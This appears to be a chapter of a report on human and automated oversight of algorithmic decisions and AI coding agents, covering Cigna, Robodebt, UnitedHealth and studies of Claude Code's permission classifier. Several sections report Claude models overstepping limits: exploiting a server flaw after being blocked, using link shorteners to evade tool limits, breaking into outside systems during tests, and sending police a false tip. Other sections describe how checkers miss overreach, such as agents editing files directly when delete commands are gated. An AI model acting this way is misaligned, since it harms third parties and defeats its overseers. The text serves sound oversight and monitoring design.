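In 2023 the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how doctors at the US health insurer Cigna denied claims. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's software, PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses that justified it. If the two didn't match, the software sent the claim to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said that the doctors signed these denials in batches without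 opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At that speed, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing every rejection by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. The speed was therefore how the system saved money, not a lapse by a few careless reviewers.

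One of these denials was for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor. The test had found a deficiency, as his own doctor suspected. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the blood was drawn, an independent reviewer read the record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. Few patients get that far, and Cigna itself had estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

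In its reply, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for about 50 fairly cheap procedures. It said the software only matches codes, uses no AI, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. Cigna added that the review doesn't deny anyone care because it happens after treatment, and that a doctor can resubmit a claim with a corrected code.

Cigna is right that matching codes isn't AI in the usual sense, and an unpaid $350 bill is less serious than a refused operation. But the 94% are claims the software paid without needing a doctor's signature, so the figure doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed the rest. Cigna maintains that its medical directors review claims where the codes don't match, but Muney and the former employees say the directors didn't review them in any ordinary sense.

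Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a federal judge dismissed the patients' claims that Cigna had improperly denied them benefits, but let them try again. According to Courthouse News, the judge allowed claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition to proceed, given Cigna's requirement that a doctor evaluate whether care was needed. Both sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, and the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California gives a trial date of November 2027.

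Whatever the court decides, doctors formally approved every PxDx denial with a signature, but they had neither the information nor the time to refuse.

### A planted command and 1,053 testers

Coding agents create a similar problem by asking for permission too often. Claude Code originally asked its user before every command and every file change. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes an alternative that Anthropic introduced that March. A second AI model, called a classifier, decides whether each risky action may go ahead. It reads the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's reasoning, so the agent's justifications can't influence the decision. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user makes the decisions again.

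In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for several plans, and it has since become the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). To justify the change, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compared the classifier with human reviewers. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the request did not run anything harmful.

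The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reported how often each blocked commands that the other missed, and the rest of this table follows from those figures.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

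Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. At a rate of 13.6%, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They did worse, perhaps because a command that looks innocent to a classifier often looks innocent to a person too. A company would therefore gain very little by adding such a reviewer after a classifier, and might lose something if the reviewer became less careful because the classifier had already checked.

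Fatigue made the testers worse at catching dangerous commands. They blocked about 17% of them early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate didn't change.

Records of ordinary use also suggest that people approve single requests too easily. Claude Code users approve 97% of them. That rate alone is weak evidence, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% of requests were bad. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than safety, but they show that people read plans. Many users have also stopped reviewing commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

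Anthropic then looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions in which a person approved the actions, 6.3% contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those that used auto mode.

Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and it gains if customers trust auto mode enough to leave agents running longer. The testers weren't working on their own code and would lose nothing if a command destroyed it. They may also not have known things an owner would, such as which database was live, although the planted commands were meant to be obvious. The study is good evidence that people approve requests without checking them carefully when little is at stake, but weaker evidence about how an engineer would act when the company's only copy of its customer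 records is at risk.

The comparison of real sessions covers only flagged ones, so 6.3% isn't the share of all manually approved sessions that go badly. Another AI model graded the harm. Users also chose the mode themselves, and Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes to production systems manually. Anyone who follows that advice will have more dangerous work in their manual sessions, which could explain some or even most of the gap.

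### How the classifier does on harder cases

The classifier misses more when the danger is less obvious. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it allowed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent at the company had gone beyond what its user authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it omits any overreach that nobody noticed.

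In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Its later study is consistent with this, because it measured typical reviewers' behaviour rather than what careful review can achieve.

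In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests that left the user's consent unclear, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", and put other people's jobs close to the user's own. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions that went beyond the user's authority, or 81%. Nearly half of these misses (51) never reached the classifier because they were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without a check since a developer can review them later. When an agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it often changed the underlying file directly. The classifier also missed 70% of the unauthorized actions it did examine. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their result with the 17%, since they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. The version they tested also came before Anthropic strengthened the classifier.

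Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same tasks in November to find out why such checks fail. They tested the automatic checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, which approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions. A stronger model didn't reliably help. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that neither the user nor the system had stated, for example that the agent could delete only the user's own files. When Yang and colleagues added one sentence giving the permitted scope, the checkers approved only 8% to 26% of those actions and also blocked fewer legitimate ones.

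| Actions the agent shouldn't take | Number | Claude Code's checker allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous planted commands | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real overreach at Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests, April 2026 | 142 | 81% |
| Ambiguous requests, November 2026 | 24 | 54% |
| The same 24 actions with the scope stated | 24 | 8% |

The rows show how much the result depends on whether the checker can tell what the user wanted, but they don't show a trend over time because the versions and methods differ. Users have an advantage in judging intent, because someone who asks an agent to tidy up old files usually knows whose files they meant. An approval request could use that knowledge only if it showed who owns the files.

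Anthropic commissioned an outside test in which none of 720 attempts to hijack its models in auto mode succeeded. But Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that outside researchers have since found attacks that work.

### Reviewers over seven months

Reviewers may also approve more readily over months, as they get used to an agent. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of reviewers' experience to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments on the code fell by 22%. The rise in approval was smaller between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%.

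Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. The changes agents submitted didn't get smaller, and approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the date. Reviewers who came to approve changes more often also tended to write fewer comments.

Another possible explanation is that the code improved. All four agents for which the researchers analysed reviewers separately received updates that year, and nobody measured the quality of their work. Better code would also explain the drop in comments, since reviewers mostly comment when they find something wrong. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, which makes it unlikely that reviewers became more lenient overall, but better agents would produce the same difference between human and agent code. The finding that experience mattered more than the date is evidence against this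 explanation, but not decisive, because each reviewer gained experience as the months passed.

A company could find out which explanation applies to its own reviewers by tracking how many approved changes later cause defects. If approvals rise and defects per change stay level or fall, the reviewers may have learned that the agent does good work. Without this check, a rising approval rate isn't proof of either explanation.

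### Which steps should need approval

Besides asking for fewer approvals, a company has to choose decisions that people are able to judge. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands. If a company cut its requests from hundreds to a handful, its reviewers might catch three times as many dangerous commands and still approve most of them.

Plans are a good choice for human approval, because the person who wants the work done can judge whether a plan would achieve it. Suppose the mail-order company's clean-up agent submits this rule to the clerk, with 20 examples: "When two records have the same name, address and email, delete the older one." In one example, the clerk notices a father and son who share an email address, and adds to the rule that the dates of birth must match. This correction prevents the mistake in every later batch, whereas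 a clerk approving 2,000 deletions one by one would have to spot it each time.

Approving the plan doesn't force the agent to follow it, so the company needs a program that rejects any deletion outside the approved rule. For less precise work, a classifier can compare each step with the plan. Yang and colleagues' results suggest this would help, because an approved plan can state the scope that ordinary requests leave out. However, the sentences they used to state the scope were complete and correct, and nobody has tested how well a classifier does when the plan leaves something out.

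An agent should need a person's approval for each step that can't be undone. Such steps are usually rare enough for this to be practical, since under 1% of the agent actions that Anthropic analysed looked irreversible. IMDA also recommends approval for high-stakes decisions and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.

An approval requirement has to cover every way the agent could produce the same effect. A company that requires approval for the "delete" command but lets the agent edit the file listing its customers still has the gap that Ji and colleagues found. Standing approvals can create another gap. About half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules approving some kinds of command in advance, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. According to IMDA, Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, lets users approve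 a command permanently but asks again if a later version of the command looks suspicious.

When no reviewer is available, IMDA recommends refusing the action by default. If the work can't wait overnight, giving a second person authority to approve is better than letting requests through automatically after a delay.

### What the approver needs

IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and making the risk clear, since a long technical log is of little use to a reviewer. CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language. For example, it describes one command as making a compressed copy of a database without changing the original.

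Such an explanation helps only if it is correct. The PocketOS agent mistook the volume it was deleting for a test volume, and an approval request could have repeated that mistake. Anthropic withholds the agent's reasoning from its classifier so that the reasoning can't sway the classifier's decision, and a human reviewer is just as easily swayed. The request should therefore include facts looked up by a separate program, such as the database's name, whether it is live, how many records it holds and the time of its last backup. The reviewer also needs to see the action's side effects, which the people who approved the November patches apparently couldn't.

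An approval request sometimes leaves out cases the reviewer needs to see. X0PA, a recruitment company described in IMDA's guidance, has people approve shortlists and final hiring decisions, and shows them each candidate's score with the reasons for it. It also trains these reviewers to watch for unusual careers that its agents may misread. But a recruiter approving a shortlist will look at the people on it, so someone the agent wrongly ranked 300th may get no human attention unless the recruiter also has to read a few rejected applications.

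Reviewers also need enough time. ProPublica's follow-up on Cigna found that in early 2022 the company's dashboards allowed four minutes for deciding whether to authorise a treatment in advance. Doctors complained that they couldn't review the cases properly in that time. An organisation can check beforehand whether its plan allows enough time by having a few experienced people review real cases without a time target. If it can't pay for that much time on every case, it has to send people fewer cases or give the system less to do.

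The reviewer must also be able to recognise a mistake. IMDA gives the example of people who have an agent write software but don't know enough about programming to judge whether the code is sound. For high-risk actions, it suggests requiring reviewers to write down their reasons. That would slow them down, but they could still do it without thinking, as the operators Bainbridge describes did with their logs, by pasting the same sentence into every form.

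### Testing the reviewers

IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change what an agent proposes, and how long they take to respond. A low override rate may mean they are approving everything, and short response times may mean they have stopped reading. Both figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret, since a good agent also produces few overrides.

Most systems measure response times that include time spent waiting in a queue. A company should instead measure how long the reviewer has the evidence open. The reviewers whom Yu and colleagues studied took a median of 3.9 hours to respond in their earlier reviews and 13.5 hours in their later ones, while commenting less, probably because the requests waited longer before anyone opened them. How managers use the data also matters. Cigna gave its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. The company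 could have used this data to find hasty reviews, but it apparently used it to track output.

IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. This can identify a careless reviewer on an otherwise careful team, but it wouldn't have helped at Cigna, where three doctors each denied more than 60,000 claims in two months. Yu and colleagues recommend rechecking long runs of approvals by the same person and rotating reviewers so that nobody reviews too much of an agent's work.

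Planted tests are more direct, and a company could use the method from Anthropic's study on its own staff. It would occasionally replace a real request with a bad one, record the answer and make sure that approval has no effect. The clerk might get one false duplicate each working day, or about 20 a month. If the clerk caught 10 of them, the true catch rate would probably be between 30% and 70%. Even catching all 20 would be consistent with missing up to about 14% of bad requests. A month of tests is therefore enough to identify an approval gate that barely works, but not to show that one is nearly perfect.

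Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting it. She also cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer. A clerk who sees too many false requests could start redoing all of the agent's work or dismiss every odd request as a test. The company can reduce this risk by keeping tests rare, telling staff they happen and revealing each one right after the decision. Some tests should be legitimate requests that look odd, so a reviewer can't pass by refusing everything unusual.

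### When a reviewer makes a bad system look safe

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by public bodies. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He adds that the requirement itself does harm, because it reassures the public about a faulty system and lets the agency and its supplier blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistakes.

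Cigna, though a private company, shows how this can happen. A doctor's signature made a software mismatch look like a medical judgment. Van Terheyden suspected that nobody had read his case, and his letter named the doctor who signed it but not the executives who had designed a process that didn't use patient files.

Without the doctors, it would have been obvious that no person was judging the denials. The denials would have been no better, but regulators might have asked sooner whether the software was good enough to decide alone. Human review can work, as it did when the outside reviewer read van Terheyden's record. Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public would be able to review both.

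A company can apply the same rule by crediting an approval gate only with the errors its reviewers catch. The refund agent makes 200 errors in 10,000 requests. Reviewers who catch half leave 100, but reviewers who do no better than Anthropic's testers leave about 173. If the company wouldn't accept 173 errors from an agent working alone, it shouldn't accept them from an agent with human approval. It should improve the review until tests show that it works, or take the dangerous actions away from the agent. The manager who sets how many cases reviewers handle per hour should also be accountable for the errors they miss at that speed.

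## Finding errors that nobody is checking for

An approval gate covers only the actions a company sends to it. Most of what a busy system produces goes out unread, and a mistake there can repeat for months because each output looks normal by itself.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. It used a fixed rule and no machine learning. A program compared people's yearly income in tax office records with the income they had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight. If the two didn't match and the person supplied no payslips, the program spread the yearly figure evenly over 26 fortnights and demanded repayment of any benefits that were too high for that average income.

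Suppose a student earned A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then stopped working and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The student's yearly income of A$20,800 averages A$800 a fortnight, so the program would flag the student as having hidden A$800 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The tax record was genuine and the division was correct, so the letter looked the same as one sent to somebody who really had hidden income.

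Before automation, staff investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year. Afterward, the department sent about 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to find payslips that could be several years old.

The department had early warnings. By January 2017 the Australian press was widely reporting complaints. That March Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department did not challenge the ruling, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt never learned of it. The government relied on averaging alone until November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began, when it conceded a Federal Court case that Deanna Amato had brought over a single debt. The court later put the total unlawfully claimed at about A$1.7 billion, from some 433,000 people.

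### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The US insurer UnitedHealth covers older patients' stays in nursing homes after they leave hospital. Its subsidiary naviHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long each patient would need to stay. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep stays within 1% of the estimate. That November the families of two patients who had died sued the company.

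The families allege that UnitedHealth used the algorithm in place of doctors' judgment and stopped paying for care that patients still needed. They also allege that the algorithm has a 90% error rate, based on the share of appeals they say patients win. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. It says the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow the rules of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans.

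In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims and let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The judge made no finding on how accurate the algorithm is or how UnitedHealth used it. The case then moved to discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents.

UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020, so if the families are right, the errors went on for about three years before the reporting and the lawsuit exposed them. A refusal reads like a judgment about one patient's recovery, and the family receiving it can't see how many other patients' stays ended on almost exactly the day the algorithm predicted.

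### Deloitte's invented references

Deloitte's A$440,000 report reviewed a system that automatically penalises Australian jobseekers who miss appointments and other obligations. The employment department published the report on 4 July 2025. About seven weeks later, the press reported that Christopher Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, had found references in it to works that didn't exist. Rudge had noticed a book credited to a scholar in a neighbouring field, which anyone working in the area would have known about if it were real.

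The corrected version, published in October, disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model. It removed 14 of the original 141 references and an invented quotation attributed to the judgment in Amato's case. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee, and the department said the report's recommendations stood.

An invented reference has an author, a title and a year, so it looks right to anyone who doesn't look it up. But checking would have taken little work. If all 14 dropped references were false, an employee who looked up 20 of the 141 at random would have had about a 90% chance of finding at least one.

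### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude took during tests and internal work. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

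Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved murder, it found a Philadelphia police tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named there. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the page contained no description. Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

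ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 October. Finding the error took 72 of those 81 days. Anthropic found it through a review of model activity that it had begun in July, according to the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026).

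The police called the delay "unacceptable", but they had not noticed the tip either. It had gone to spam, and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found it only after Anthropic told them. The spam filter spared detectives a false lead, but it also hid the message from the people most likely to complain.

### Signals an operator can watch

Complaints are often the first sign of trouble, but most organisations handle them one at a time. An employee who settled a single Robodebt complaint saw only one person with missing payslips. Somebody has to sort complaints by cause to see that thousands involve the same calculation.

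An organisation should also record how many people appeal, how many win and on what grounds. When an appeal succeeds because a rule is wrong, the organisation has to review every other case in which it applied that rule. If it corrects only the winner's case, as the Australian department did, the other people affected are left with wrong decisions and the rule keeps producing more.

Reversals by staff show where people who know the work disagree with the system, and a cluster in one type of case is a good reason to look closer. Managers can destroy this signal by discouraging reversals. If UnitedHealth's managers did tell staff to stay within 1% of nH Predict's estimate, a low reversal rate there would show only that staff followed orders.

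A sudden change in the mix of decisions can point to an error even when nobody complains. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealth's insurance arm refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The figures don't show that nH Predict caused the increase, since refusals can double for good reasons, such as sicker patients or new rules. But somebody inside the company should have had to explain the change. The comparison has to include the period before automation, because a system that has been wrong since its first day will show no change afterwards.

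What an agent does after it is blocked is an important signal. Bot Mutiny describes one of the workarounds that Anthropic disclosed, in which the model couldn't reach a university-hosted tool that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and ran commands on the server.

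IMDA recommends alerts when an agent attempts unauthorised access or calls a tool too many times within a set period. Such a count would catch an agent that repeats the same blocked request fifty times, but the agent at the university tried another way to get access. A better alert would record each refusal and show a reviewer the agent's next few actions, particularly if they involve the same server or data. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones should pause the agent until a person has reviewed them.

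None of this helps much without a log that lets someone reconstruct a single case. For a benefit decision, the log would hold the person's data as it stood on the day of the decision, the version of the rule or model used, the documents the system retrieved, each action and its result, and the name of anyone who reviewed the decision. Anthropic could quote the tip word for word in October because it had kept the record of the session.

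The log should also record what the system tried and failed to do, and nobody should be able to delete entries. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose payroll agent IMDA describes, records every step, including blocked actions, in a ledger designed to expose tampering. Logs can also suggest why an error happened, although an agent's recorded reasoning, like its later explanations, is less useful for proving the cause. When Singapore's government and Google tested an agent that filled in applications for social assistance, it often included personal details that the application didn't need. In its recorded reasoning, it sometimes considered them relevant and sometimes assumed it had to include everything it had received.

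Detailed logs are expensive to store and can hold a lot of personal data. An organisation that can't keep them all should start with logs of payments, changes to records and decisions that go against a customer.

### Why few appeals don't mean few errors

A manager who sees that only 0.2% of people appeal can't conclude that the other 99.8% received the right decision. The allegations against UnitedHealth show why. Suppose an insurer refuses 10,000 claims, 0.2% of the patients appeal, and 90% of them win. That makes 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The error rate could then be anywhere from 0.18%, if every other refusal was correct, to 99.98%, if every other refusal was wrong.

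The 90% isn't an error rate either, because people who appeal are more likely than others to have a strong case. Appeals also often succeed across the industry. KFF, a US health policy organisation, found that patients in private Medicare plans appealed about 12% of refused prior-approval requests in 2023 and won about 82% of those appeals, at least in part. A high success rate is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't distinguish insurers that use an algorithm from those that don't.

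People fail to appeal for many reasons unrelated to whether the decision was right. They may be ill, unsure how to appeal, or unaware that software was involved, and some will pay a small debt just to be rid of it. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal its automated refusals. Many Robodebt recipients no longer had the payslips they would have needed to challenge the debt.

An organisation can estimate how many errors went unappealed by reviewing a random sample of the cases where nobody appealed. If the insurer chose 300 of the 9,980 unappealed refusals at random and careful reviewers found 60 to be wrong, it could estimate that about 20% of all the unappealed refusals were wrong, and probably between 16% and 25%. That is close to 2,000 patients, compared with the 18 who won their appeals.

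### How many decisions to check

Suppose a system makes 20,000 decisions a day and gets 1% of them, or 200, wrong. A check of one random decision has a 99% chance of finding no error. If the checks are independent, *n* checks have a 0.99<sup>*n*</sup> chance of finding no errors, and so a 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup> chance of finding at least one.

This assumes that the checker recognises every error. If the checker recognises only half, each check has a 0.5% chance of revealing an error, and the formula becomes 1 − 0.995<sup>*n*</sup>.

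| Decisions checked | Chance of finding an error if the checker recognises all | If the checker recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% |
| 600 | 99.8% | 95% |

A checker who misses half the errors has to check twice as many decisions to do as well as one who catches them all. The number of decisions the system makes hardly affects how many need checking, so random checks are practical even for large systems. A check of 300 would work about as well at 200,000 decisions a day.

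Finding one error is much easier than measuring the error rate. A perfect checker who looked at 300 decisions would find three errors on an average day. But three errors in 300 are consistent with a true rate from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or between 40 and 580 wrong decisions a day. Even finding no errors in 300 checks doesn't rule out a rate of nearly 1%, so the company should combine weeks of results before concluding that the system is improving.

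The half that the checker misses may also all be of one kind. An auditor who checked Robodebt letters by repeating the program's calculation would have got the same answer every time and approved every letter. A larger sample doesn't help if the checker can't recognise the error. Comparing a few dozen letters with evidence the program hadn't used, such as payslips from the employer, would have been enough to reveal the problem.

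### Targeted checks for rare, severe errors

If one decision in 20,000 is disastrous, such as one that cuts off a seriously ill person's only income, that happens about once a day. A random daily check of 300 decisions has a 1.5% chance of including that day's case, so the company would wait 67 days on average to find one, or 133 days if the checker recognised only half of the disastrous decisions they read. To have a 95% chance of finding it the same day, the checker would have to read 19,000 decisions.

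The company would do better to look where such errors are most likely. It might list the decisions that stop a payment completely, affect someone with a recorded illness, or involve an unusually large amount. If that list has 200 decisions a day and contains 80% of the disastrous ones, reading all of it would catch that 80%, provided the checker recognises them. The other 100 of the 300 daily checks can stay random.

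The random part is still necessary because a targeted list contains only the dangers somebody thought of. Anthropic's instructions to Claude Haiku 4.5 named five kinds of forbidden action, and a list of sessions to check based on those instructions would have left out a free, anonymous form. A random check might have found it eventually. Results from the two groups also have to stay separate, because the error rate among the riskiest 200 decisions is a poor guide to the rate among the other 19,800.

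### Using another AI system as the monitor

An AI monitor can read every decision and help staff find far more errors than random checks would. If the monitor flags 90% of the 200 daily errors and wrongly flags 2% of the 19,800 correct decisions, staff would receive 576 flagged decisions, of which 180 are wrong. They would find about six errors by reading 576 randomly chosen decisions.

Anthropic has used monitoring on a much larger scale. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet access. After finding the fourth, the company searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' sessions. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those, a task that would have taken one person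 working full time about 150 years at two minutes per transcript.

The same investigation shows how a monitor can miss things. Anthropic's earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts relied on an AI agent and overlooked a set of sessions that also had internet access, including one with a break-in from January. The company noticed them in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A monitor can review only the transcripts it is given, and preparing files for an outside organization helped reveal that some had been left out.

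The larger search found no further cases as severe as the four break-ins. Anthropic published that result on 9 September and discovered the police tip 19 days later. The tip doesn't contradict the result, because a false tip is less severe than a break-in, but its later discovery shows that whether a search finds anything depends on what it was designed to find.

Monitors can also find faults in an agent's environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that automated monitors found several misconfigured test environments that models had made use of, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems. When a company fixes such a fault, agents can't make use of it in later sessions.

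The more serious weakness is that a monitor may miss the same errors as the system it checks. If both use the same model, they may misread the same ambiguous sentence, and if both use the same documents, neither will catch a mistake in them. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company in IMDA's collection, built an agent that answers security questionnaires from a client's files, with another language model judging whether each answer matches the evidence. Early versions of the agent sometimes relied on expired documents. An answer that repeats an expired policy matches the evidence, so a judge that sees only that document has no basis for rejecting it. Cyber Sierra solved the problem by labelling documents with their version and expiry date, so the agent received only current ones.

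Using a different model as the monitor will probably help somewhat, but giving the monitor different information should help more. An AI monitor that had only the tax records and the averaging rule would have confirmed every Robodebt letter, however capable it was. Even a simple program could have found the errors if it had access to payslips.

It is also hard to know how good a monitor is. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has built tools that blocked all the disclosed cases in testing. Blocking known cases is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't show how the tools would do on a kind of action nobody has seen yet. Planted errors are a better test if the people who write them haven't worked on the monitor. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, responded to the disclosure by calling for independent third-party verification.

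The most direct test is for people to keep checking some of the decisions the monitor passed. In the example, the monitor misses 20 errors a day among 19,424 unflagged decisions. Randomly checking 300 of these each day gives about a 27% chance of finding at least one error on any given day, and about a 95% chance over ten days. An error found this way deserves far more attention than one the monitor flagged, because the monitor may be missing a whole class of similar errors.

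## Widening autonomy in stages and narrowing it again

A company can use random checks and planted tests to estimate how often an agent errs, then decide how much more the agent may do alone. IMDA recommends introducing agents gradually because nobody can test beforehand for everything an agent will encounter in live use.

### Five stages for a returns agent

Suppose the mail-order company wants an agent to decide on returns. Customers send 10,000 requests a month, and the company will accept wrong decisions on up to 1% of small refunds.

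The agent starts in shadow mode, recording a decision on each request while employees handle the requests as before. Employees shouldn't see the agent's decision first, or they may just agree with it. A senior employee then judges the cases where the two decisions differ, without knowing which came from the agent, since the original employee may have been wrong. Some matching decisions also need checking, because the agent and the employee may have relied on the same outdated policy.

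Shadow mode adds little expense because the staff were already doing the work, but it only tests decisions that don't depend on the agent's earlier actions. If the agent would have asked the customer for a photo and the employee didn't, the company can't learn what the agent would have done with the photo. An agent that works over many steps also needs trial runs on a test copy of the company's systems.

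Next, the agent drafts replies, which employees edit and send. The company keeps both versions to see what employees correct. Some organisations have no plans to go further. At Bank of Singapore, part of the banking group OCBC, agents draft memos on where a client's wealth came from, and staff validate the memos and make the decisions.

In the third stage, the agent prepares each refund in the payment system and an employee approves it. Reviewers may approve more readily as they get used to an agent, so a high approval rate isn't a good reason to move to the next stage. The company should carefully check a sample of what the agent proposed and plant some bad requests to test the reviewers.

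The agent then pays a few refunds on its own. The company might pick refunds under $20 on unopened items and give the agent a random 10% of them. If customers make 4,000 such requests a month, the agent handles 400 and can lose less than $8,000 a month, even if every payment is wrong. Because the requests are chosen at random, the company can fairly compare the agent with the employees who handle the other 90%. If employees passed on only the easy requests, the agent would look better than them only because its requests were easier.

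After that, the company widens the scope one change at a time: first a larger share of requests, then larger refunds, then new kinds of request. If it changed two things at once and errors rose, it would struggle to tell which change was responsible. IMDA suggests starting with experienced users, trusted tools and lower-risk internal systems.

| Stage | Evidence for moving on | What sends the agent back |
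|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | No errors in 300 random decisions | It stays here until a corrected version passes on new cases |
| Drafts | No errors in 300 random drafts, as they stood before editing | A draft that invents a rule or a promise |
| Approval of each action | No errors in 300 random proposals, and reviewers catch most planted errors | An action that differs from the approved one, or reviewers who miss planted errors |
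| A small share of low-risk cases | No errors in 300 random refunds, and no more complaints than about employees' refunds | A payment outside the limits, or an error rate clearly above 1% |
| Wider scope | The same evidence again for each new kind of case | The same events, or a change that makes the record out of date |

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes a similar progression in four stages, from agents that only recommend to agents that act alone within set policies. Under this framework, each promotion should depend on demonstrated reliability, but the organisation sets the thresholds. The table's figure of 300 comes from the company's 1% tolerance.

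### How much a clean record proves

As with random checks, an agent with a failure rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of handling *n* cases without a failure. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the clean record. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean cases, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is under 1%, because an agent that failed 1% of the time would handle 300 cases without a failure only about one time in 20.

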